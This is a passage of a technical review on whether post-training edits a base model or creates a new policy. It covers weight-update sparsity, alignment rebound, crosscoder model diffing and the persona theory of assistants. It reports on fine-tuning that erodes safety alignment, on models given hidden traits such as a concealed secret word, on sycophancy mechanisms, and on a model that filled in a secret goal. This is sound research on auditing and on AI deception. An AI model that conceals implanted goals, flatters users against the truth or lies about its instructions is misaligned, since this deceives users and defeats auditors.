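The number of unchanged weights depends heavily on how the computer stores them. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight there has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) used a typical learning rate of 0.000003, and a weight moves roughly that far in one step. A weight near 0.02 would therefore need about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

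They found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small changes add up. In the earlier forgetting experiments, training entirely in 32-bit precision produced equally good models with no sparsity.

Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight near 0.0005, the stored value can change by two steps and still count as unchanged. Their appendix shows how much this tolerance affects the results for some models.

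| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, preference training (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B, preference training (DPO) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test that detects any change in a weight's stored value. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, at 36% to 92% compared with 0.6% to 18.8%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms this difference for several reinforcement-learning algorithms. But the lowest shares of unchanged weights for reinforcement learning came from two versions of a model trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks, which had changed over 60% of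 its weights. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always keep the share of changed weights between 5% and 30%.

Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. But they don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because a steady push in one direction would eventually show up in the 32-bit copy. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed more of the same weights than chance would predict. They argue that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates towards certain weights and that rounding hides the smaller movements elsewhere. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a follow-up to the original study, also attributes the sparsity to a combination of near-zero updates and rounding. A weight that appears unchanged has therefore often moved, but too little for the format to record.

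### One strong direction among many faint ones

The finding of nearly full rank needs a similar qualification, because exact rank counts a barely detectable pattern the same as a dominant one. Rounding the entries of a rank-one matrix is usually enough to raise its rank.

Cai, Cao and colleagues therefore tested how much each pattern contributes in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025). They took the strongest rank-one part of each update, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the starting model. On average, the resulting model had 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. They describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but the figure is the ratio of the two models' accuracies. If training had raised a score from 60% to 80%, a model that scored 79.2% would count as 99% recovered, although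 it had only 96% of the gain. Even so, one direction per matrix produced most of the gain. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a matching pattern, with one dominant component followed by a long tail of weaker ones.

Models trained with SFT or distillation needed many more directions, and their updates were 10 to 100 times larger. By these measures, reinforcement learning looks much more like an edit than SFT does, which is not what we would expect if reinforcement learning were the stage that produces a new policy.

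### Why the size of a weight change says little about behavior

A very small change to the weights can have a large effect. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, and used fixed random matrices to turn them into updates throughout the network. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Training them with supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 83%.

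The first comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because Morris and colleagues also report an evaluation in which the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same problems. Some of the rise may be due only to the answer format the test expects. The results on a wider set of six mathematics benchmarks are more persuasive. The average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights.

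This experiment fits the edit view if we measure a change by the length of its description, although the trained model solved many problems it had previously failed. The number of trained values also differs from the number of changed weights, because 13 numbers can change weights throughout the network.

Conversely, a large change to the weights can have no effect on behavior. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices so that the individual weights changed but the network's outputs did not. When they then trained the rotated model, the updates no longer fell on the usual weights. The share and location of the changed weights therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The toy experiment on forgetting also showed that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

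An evaluator can still use the update matrices to see which stage changed which parts of the network, and two checkpoints with identical weights will behave identically. But an evaluator can't tell what the model will do from a finding that training altered only 10% of the weights.

### The elasticity account

Trying to reverse the change tests the edit view more directly. If alignment is a thin layer over an intact base model, a little further training should remove that layer and expose the base model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this happens, and they call the tendency elasticity.

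Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives a one-in-eight probability takes three bits to encode, so better predictions mean shorter files. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and training divides its capacity among the datasets. They consider a model trained on a large dataset that stands for pretraining, a smaller one that stands for alignment, and a very small third one that disturbs the balance. They prove that as the third grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger, compression of the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring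 less.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes the model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train in sequence and may include no pretraining text in the later stages. It also assumes a particular statistical form for the datasets. Even if the theorem carries over to real training, it shows that alignment fades faster than pretraining, not that the model returns to the base model. A model could lose its refusals and still differ from the base model.

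Ji and colleagues derive two predictions. One, which they call resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so moving it towards alignment should be harder than moving it back. To test this, they saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected responses from each. They trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses (forwards). Training backwards produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. However, some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the loss also depends on how predictable the responses are. All three checkpoints came from SFT, so the experiment never trained a model back to the base model.

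Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model falls back faster. The team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either safe answers or favorable film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started higher but fell more steeply before levelling off. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining data, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

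These curves match what elasticity predicts, but training on unsafe answers would make almost any model less safe. A score that levels off near the base model's score also doesn't show that the rest of the model's behavior has returned to what it was before alignment.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this because they used harmless instruction data and measured KL divergence from both the pretrained and the aligned model. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples, selected by the size of the gradient they produced.

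| Model and training examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, high gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, high gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |

The high-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and easier to attack, even though the data was harmless. This supports the idea that models are pulled back towards the base. But the Llama model remained much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one, so it lost some of its safety without returning most of the way to the base. The high-gradient examples also tended to require very short answers, so part of the movement may be a change in answer format. When Bach and colleagues looked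 for gradients that pointed from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, they found only modest correlations in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

### When behavior returns but the model does not

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the pretraining data. They define S as the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and split the effect of SFT on S into a driving force from the training examples and a rebound force from the model's current distribution. In their simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one answer doesn't affect the scores of others, the rebound force is

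−S · Σp² + (1 − S) · Σq²

Here p is the probability distribution over the model's aligned answers, and q is the distribution over its misaligned ones. As an example, let S be 0.95 and the misaligned answers be spread evenly over ten options. The force is −0.945 if every aligned answer has the same wording, but only −0.09 if the aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten options. The formula does not include the base model. The force reverses direction when a model gives mostly misaligned answers, and Huang and colleagues did find that models trained on harmful advice recovered quickly with good data.

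They tested the effect of narrow training with four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets scored lower on safety and lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions. This is consistent with the formula, though they could not measure the forces directly in models of this size.

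The more important experiment tests what remains of the first training after the behavior has returned to baseline. Huang and colleagues started with base models that had received some basic instruction training, and trained them on a first dataset for 128 to 1,024 steps. They then trained each model on opposite examples until its score was within half a percentage point of the baseline for safety and film-review sentiment, or within three points for misalignment. After that, they measured the probability each model assigned to the first dataset. The table shows the average increase in log-probability over the base model, in nats per token, across three runs of Gemma 2 2B.

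| First dataset | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 0.232 | 0.274 | 0.308 | 0.336 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.127 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.128 | 0.135 |
| Harmful advice | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.226 | 0.183 |

None of the models had returned to the base model's distribution. An increase of 0.336 nats per token makes each token of a safe answer about 40% more probable on average, which multiplies the probability of a 100-token answer by nearly 400 trillion. But the models were no safer than the baseline on the test.

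Both can be true because the test measures only how often the model answers safely. Suppose a base model answers safely half the time, and its safe answers are split evenly between short refusals and explanations. Training teaches it to explain, and later training on unsafe answers brings the safety rate back down to half. The remaining safe answers may now nearly all be explanations, so the distribution of answers can differ from the base model's even though the safety rate is the same.

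The simple comparison with the base model probably overstates how much the first dataset left behind, because the second dataset contained more film reviews, or more answers to similar questions, and would have made such text more probable by itself. A model trained only on the opposite examples would have helped control for this. The increase with longer initial training is better evidence, and it appears in every run for safe answers and both kinds of reviews. But it is much smaller than the total. For positive reviews, 0.108 of the 0.127 nats was already present after 128 steps. The results for harmful advice are noisy.

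The imprint also affected later learning. When Huang and colleagues retrained the matched models on the first dataset, those with longer initial training relearned the behavior faster. They conclude that an auditor shouldn't rely on behavior alone, because a model that appears to have lost a harmful tendency may regain it after only a few steps of training. Measuring the imprint directly requires the earlier training data, which an outside auditor rarely has, though the auditor could try data they suspect was used.

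These findings weaken reversal as a test of the edit view. Easy reversal shows that a particular behavior is fragile, but it doesn't show that the base model has survived intact. Huang and colleagues say their results are compatible with a pull towards pretraining, but that this pull alone can't explain why the remaining difference depends on the length of earlier training. Their theory covers only SFT on limited data, so it may not apply to the long reinforcement-learning runs that matter most for the new-policy view. The base model can also have a lasting effect on later models. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that fine-tuned models remain compatible with the internal representations of the models they came from.

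## Comparing internal representations

A fine-tuned model can stay compatible with its base model's internal representations yet gain new concepts or use old ones in different situations. Researchers look for such changes by comparing the two models' activations, which is called model diffing. They should find important new features if the new-policy view is right, and mostly old ones if the edit view is right. The usual tool can both miss new features and mistake old ones for new, so counting new features can't settle the question.

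### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. They designed it to follow features through the layers of one model, then used it to match features between two models. Comparing a base model with its aligned version takes five steps.

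1. Run both models on the same text, usually a mixture of web pages and conversations, and record the activations of one layer at every token.
2. Train a single sparse autoencoder, the crosscoder, to reconstruct both sets of activations from one list of features.
3. Sort the features into shared, base-only and aligned-only.
4. Read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and propose what it represents.
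5. Add the feature's direction to a model's activations while it writes, or subtract it, and check whether the behavior changes as expected. Researchers call this steering.

For each token, the crosscoder gives every feature a strength f, which is zero for nearly all of them. Both models share these strengths, but each feature has two directions, b for the base model and c for the aligned model. The reconstruction of the base model's activations is the sum of f · b over all features, plus a constant, and the aligned model's reconstruction uses c in the same way. Training minimises

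loss = ‖base activations − reconstruction‖² + ‖aligned activations − reconstruction‖² + λ · Σ f · ( ‖b‖ + ‖c‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first two terms penalise inaccurate reconstruction. The last, called an L1 penalty, charges for every active feature at a price set by λ, which keeps the list of active features short.

If a concept exists only in the aligned model, its base direction has nothing to reconstruct, and the penalty should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative lengths of their two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

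½ · [ 1 + ( ‖c‖ − ‖b‖ ) / max( ‖b‖, ‖c‖ ) ]

Features that score below 0.1 count as base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as aligned-only. A feature with length 2 in the aligned model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.975, so it is aligned-only.

When researchers plot these scores for a real pair of models, they typically see three separate peaks, but features in the shared group can still differ between the two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a version trained only to be helpful. Most shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but some pointed in quite different or opposing directions. The team interprets these as the same features used differently.

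### Concepts that only look new

Minder and colleagues used the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to test whether aligned-only features are really absent from the base model. They identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and that a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the aligned model's activations and one of length 0.25 to the base model's. The loss is lowest when each reconstructed vector is shorter than the true one by λ/2, or 0.3, or has length zero if the true one is shorter than that. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs vectors of length 1.7 and 0. The concept gets the highest possible novelty score, even though the base model has it in a weaker form.

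The second is latent decoupling. A shared feature with length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss at full strength. An aligned-only feature and a base-only feature, each with length 1, together add the same amount. The loss does not favor the single shared feature, so the crosscoder may split one concept in two, making it look as if alignment added one feature and removed another when nothing changed. Minder and colleagues found aligned-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction, as expected under this explanation.

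To detect both artifacts, they took each aligned-only feature and calculated the scale at which it best fit the base model's activations. They did the same for the aligned model and divided the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the aligned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Finding the concept in the missed part indicates shrinkage, and finding it in the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

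With the standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to be aligned-only, but most of them failed this test. The team then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it removes the pressure to shrink weak directions. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because they would take up two of the limited places. With BatchTopK, substantially fewer features appeared to be aligned-only, and most of them passed.

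The team also tested whether the surviving features affect behavior. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the aligned model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the aligned model's own. To compare the two crosscoders fairly, they used the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest novelty scores. The higher-scoring half of these reduced the divergence near the start of replies by 50%, and the lower-scoring half by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the novelty score did not distinguish the features with larger effects.

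Many of the surviving features are easy to interpret. Several relate to refusals and have different triggers, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks that stereotype a group. One activates when the user states something false. Another responds to questions about personal experience, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?"

But about 40% of the aligned-only features respond mostly to the chat template's markers. Another hybrid used the aligned model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else. It came as close to the aligned model as the hybrid with the higher-scoring half of the features, or slightly closer. Much of what looks new may therefore reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format.

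Even a feature that passes every test may not be a new concept. Suppose the base model's refusal feature is active when a character in a text refuses something, and the aligned model's becomes active earlier, while the model is still reading a dangerous request. At the tokens of the request, the feature is active only in the aligned model. Because the crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token, shared by both models, it can represent this change in timing as an aligned-only feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one active on different occasions, which is the distinction between the two views.

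Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a pattern that fits the second possibility. Their crosscoders classified almost equal numbers of features as exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. If post-training mainly added concepts, we would expect more exclusive features in the aligned model. In simulated data, they produced the same symmetry by giving both models the same concepts but making some of those concepts active at different times in each model. They consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the symmetry in real models.

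### The bias towards shared features

A crosscoder can also miss real differences, because even the largest dictionaries have room for only some of a model's concepts. Suppose that representing a concept improves the reconstruction of one model by 3 units and adds a penalty of 1. The net benefit is 2 for a concept found in only one model and 4 for a concept found in both. If two models share 1,000 equally common concepts and the aligned model has 200 new ones, a crosscoder with 1,000 places will fill them all with shared concepts, and the comparison will show no concepts added by post-training.

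Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that this competition also affects the exclusive features that are learned. In simulations with ample capacity, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. When capacity was limited, the exclusive ones became active more often, apparently because each had to combine several concepts to be learned at all. In real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. An analyst who ignored uninterpretable features would therefore miss a disproportionate share of the differences.

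The method thus partly assumes the edit view, because its limited capacity goes first to structure that explains both models. The L1 penalty causes the opposite error by making some shared structure look new, and nobody knows how much the two errors offset each other in a given comparison. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK removes most of this false novelty, but structure still competes for capacity.

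One remedy is to reserve some features for the structure the models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These features captured much of what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features then represented single, recognizable concepts, many related to chatbot behavior and software tool use.

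*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before fine-tuning, trains it further, and tracks how its features change. This makes the earlier model the reference from the start.

### Delta-Crosscoder

The bias towards shared features matters most when fine-tuning is narrow, because a small change contributes very little to the total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train the crosscoder to predict the difference between the models as well as their separate activations. They add the term

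‖ (fine-tuned activations − original activations) − Σ f · (c − b) ‖²

where b and c are now a feature's directions in the original and fine-tuned models. The sum covers only the 80% of the dictionary reserved for non-shared features, so shared features can't absorb the difference. To make small changes easier to detect, the team also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

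Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models that other researchers had deliberately given an unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word to conceal or a tendency to give risky financial advice. It found a feature that controlled the trait in all ten. The crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on no more than five. Most of these models started from a finished assistant, so the experiment shows that the method can find a narrow change, but it doesn't show what post-training did to a pretrained model.

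A method that is biased towards differences might also find ones that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing a model with an identical copy. Every non-shared feature had nearly equal lengths in both, with scores between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal. The result is reassuring, but the test is rather easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Comparing two models trained on the same data in a different order would be a harder test, because they would differ in many ways that don't matter.

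The team also steered the original models with the features they had found. In one case, fine-tuning had taught a model that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim but endorsed it after the researchers added the feature's direction to its activations. The features for misaligned behavior passed a similar test, and Kassem and colleagues describe them as capabilities already present in the original model but normally inactive.

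The baking example shows why steering alone is weak evidence of inheritance. The false belief came from documents written for the experiment, which the original model wasn't trained on, yet steering the original model still produced it. The added vector carries information from the fine-tuned model. The result shows that the original model's later layers can use that information, but not that the original model would have produced the vector itself. Stronger evidence would require the feature to become active in the original model on ordinary text.

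### Why narrow training is easy to read

Success on such test models may not carry over to ordinary post-training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with implanted traits and found traces of those traits without a crosscoder. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, subtracted the activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They converted the average into a list of related words and also used it to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words included "culinary", and the steered model inserted recipes into unrelated answers.

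An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to try to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. With five questions to the models, it identified at least the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. When this constant component was removed, the models predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. Adding more ordinary documents brought the effect of steering close to normal levels, but the models learned the false facts less thoroughly, and one model learned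 them much less thoroughly.

Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of topics, left little or no trace. So a method that succeeds on narrowly trained models may be detecting a constant signal that a commercial assistant lacks. Kassem and colleagues used the same kinds of test models, so their ten successes may be weak evidence of how Delta-Crosscoder would perform on full post-training.

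The choice of reference mattered surprisingly little for these traces. For two families of models with implanted false facts, the team used the pretrained base as the reference instead of the chat model. The agent did about equally well, even though the difference now included all of post-training as well as the narrow training. An auditor could therefore find a late, narrow change by comparing a model with its pretrained base. But the result also shows that one late change can dominate the average difference and hide the broader effects of post-training.

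### Comparing models with no common ancestor

Crosscoders can compare unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They also compared OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched corresponding stretches of text. They divided the crosscoder's dictionary of features into a large shared part and a small part for each model. The crosscoder could not use features from one model's part to reconstruct the other model's activations.

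The researchers found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The unmodified model refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made the model produce propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In the second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

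Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and some narrower features about Chinese politics in only two or three. "Exclusive" refers only to how a model represents something. Llama presumably knows the Party's positions, but has no single direction that plays the same part in its behavior.

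An evaluator can therefore use another assistant as the reference, which helps when a developer hasn't released the base model or when the goal is to choose which of two assistants to deploy. But this comparison can't show which stage of training produced a feature. The Communist Party feature could have come from Qwen's pretraining text or from its post-training, and an evaluator would need Qwen's earlier checkpoints to find out.

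The comparison also weakens an argument for the edit view. The researchers took a persona direction (see the next section) that produces sycophancy in Llama, translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared features, and got very similar behavior. If models from different companies have matching representations, a match between a base model and its aligned version may partly reflect training on similar text. To show that an aligned model is unusually close to its base, an evaluator would also need to measure how close it is to an unrelated model.

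Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Their early experiments on such pairs produced the mirrored features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe. The method may therefore be least reliable for the comparison that matters most here.

### Two mechanisms traced back to the base model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying one known behavior and checking whether the parts responsible for it exist in the base model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, did this for a form of flattery. They chose science questions that a model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong after the user states a wrong answer. To find the responsible attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, they replaced each head's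 output at the end of the prompt with its output from a run without the user's opinion. They then measured how far this moved the model back towards its original answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full recovery.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one group of attention heads brings in the user's opinion, and a later group retrieves the answer. Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Seven of the ten most influential opinion heads and nine of the ten answer heads were the same in the base model. The answer heads had almost identical effects before and after post-training, but the ten strongest opinion heads in the aligned model had more than twice the average effect they had in the base model.

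This is unusually direct evidence for the edit view, because it identifies an inherited mechanism and shows that it became stronger. But the base model was given plain text and the aligned model a chat template, which may account for some of the increase. The wrong answer in the base model's text was also a bare statement, not attributed to a user. The base model already had a mechanism for relying on an answer given earlier in the text, which is useful for predicting documents and becomes sycophancy only in an assistant. When a user merely asks "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads leads the aligned model to abandon its answer, and Chen and colleagues did not look for those heads in the base model.

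For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside an urn. He then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the emotion from the activations of base and instruction-tuned models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the probes scored 0.988 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.981 for the instruction-tuned version, so post-training did not create the information needed to tell emotions apart.

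Instruction tuning may have changed how the models organise information about emotion. Keeman measured how tightly activations cluster by emotion and found that instruction tuning made the clusters tighter in Llama but looser in Gemma.

| Measure | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the opinion heads, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Average effect of the answer heads, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.12 |
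| Accuracy of emotion probes, Llama 3 8B | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Clustering by emotion, Llama 3 8B | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| Clustering by emotion, Gemma 2 9B | 0.089 | 0.038 |

The base models' probe scores are so close to 1 that the test had almost no room to show an improvement from post-training. A probe also shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it in the same way. Keeman copied activations between prompts to test their effects, but some tests used as few as eight pairs. The clustering results come from a small set of scenes, and he treats them as exploratory.

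### Are inherited features easier to find?

Emotions and stated opinions are common in human writing, so a base model is likely to represent them. Researchers who start with a familiar concept and look for it in both models will tend to find that the post-trained model inherited it from the base model. Post-training might also produce features that people have no ready word for, such as a combination of cues that predicts how a grader will score an answer. Researchers are unlikely to train a probe for such a feature, and an analyst reading the passages that activate it most might dismiss it as noise.

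Crosscoders don't require choosing a concept in advance, but they may also find inherited features more easily than new ones. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulations, every type of crosscoder learned shared concepts before those exclusive to one model. Their divided dictionary shortened the delay and recovered more exclusive concepts, but it also produced more false alarms.

In Minder and colleagues' hybrid experiment, using all of the crosscoder's features reduced the hybrid's divergence from the aligned model by 78% near the start of replies, but by only 59% over whole replies. Using only the part of the aligned model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct brought the hybrid slightly closer to the aligned model over whole replies than the features did. At least half of the difference in behavior could therefore come from activations that nobody has yet sorted into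 inherited or new.

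## Testing whether the Assistant is a character the base model could already play

Sorting features into inherited and new doesn't show how they combine to produce an assistant's behavior. One theory is that they make up a character, the Assistant, which post-training developed from characters the base model could already play. If so, the base model explains much about the aligned model even where their outputs differ widely. Researchers have tested the theory by looking for characters in the models' activations and by studying what aligned models write when it isn't the Assistant's turn.

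### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave the name "persona selection model" to an older idea, which they reduced to two claims. The first is that during pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. The second is that post-training refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, and that people who use the finished product mainly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues credit several academic papers and two essays for the idea. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the sources of its text, and nostalgebraist discussed the same theme in *the void* (2025).

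Minder and colleagues define a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behavior. If the theory is true, an evaluator should therefore be able to use what the Assistant does in some situations to predict what it does in others.

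The theory separates the character from the network. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The base model had David write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, it needed a representation of what David wanted, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the network wanted the job. Similarly, it can make sense to discuss the Assistant's values without attributing them to the network.

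The theory doesn't require the Assistant to explain everything an aligned model does, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much it explains. The theory allows for characters that aren't human, and features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active while a model talks to a user. The finished Assistant doesn't have to appear anywhere in the pretraining text. Minder and colleagues describe it as assembled from fragments of many speakers, and worry that it may therefore have values nobody intended. On this account, the base model had all the parts, but post-training may have combined them in a way that no pretraining text did.

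### How this differs from conditioning

On the stricter view, fine-tuning is conditioning, and each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with a model that should keep its system prompt secret. A developer could train it to reply "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model assigns a 90% probability to the assistant being honest and 10% to it being a liar.

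| Reply in the training example | Chance an honest assistant gives it | Chance a liar gives it | Probability of "honest" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| "I can't say" | 60% | 20% | 96% |

A single example of the first kind would make the liar the more probable speaker, and the model might then lie about other things. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this exactly, but the case shows why the theory predicts that training on one narrow behavior can change many others.

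Under strict conditioning, training doesn't change the characters, and the network remains a predictor of text in every context. Under the persona selection model, training can also change the Assistant itself, by giving it a combination of traits that no earlier character had, and can change other parts of the network. So evidence against strict conditioning isn't necessarily evidence against the persona selection model.

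Some experiments are consistent with both accounts. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. Training on statements about a character had changed how the model played that character.

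The behavior of finished assistants is weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar with phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our biology", and a Claude model that was running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded either remark, but a model that draws on human characters could easily produce both. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping just before it named a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway AI in stories and essays. This suggests that the words came from such writing, but it isn't evidence that the model had that goal, because the researchers' text already presented it as having a secret goal.

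The theory can also explain cases of the opposite kind. Assistants make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network's limited ability, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. They may be right. But if humanlike behavior counts as support for the theory and other behavior counts as poor execution, examples interpreted after the fact are a weak test of it. Predictions made before an experiment would be much more convincing.

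### Persona vectors

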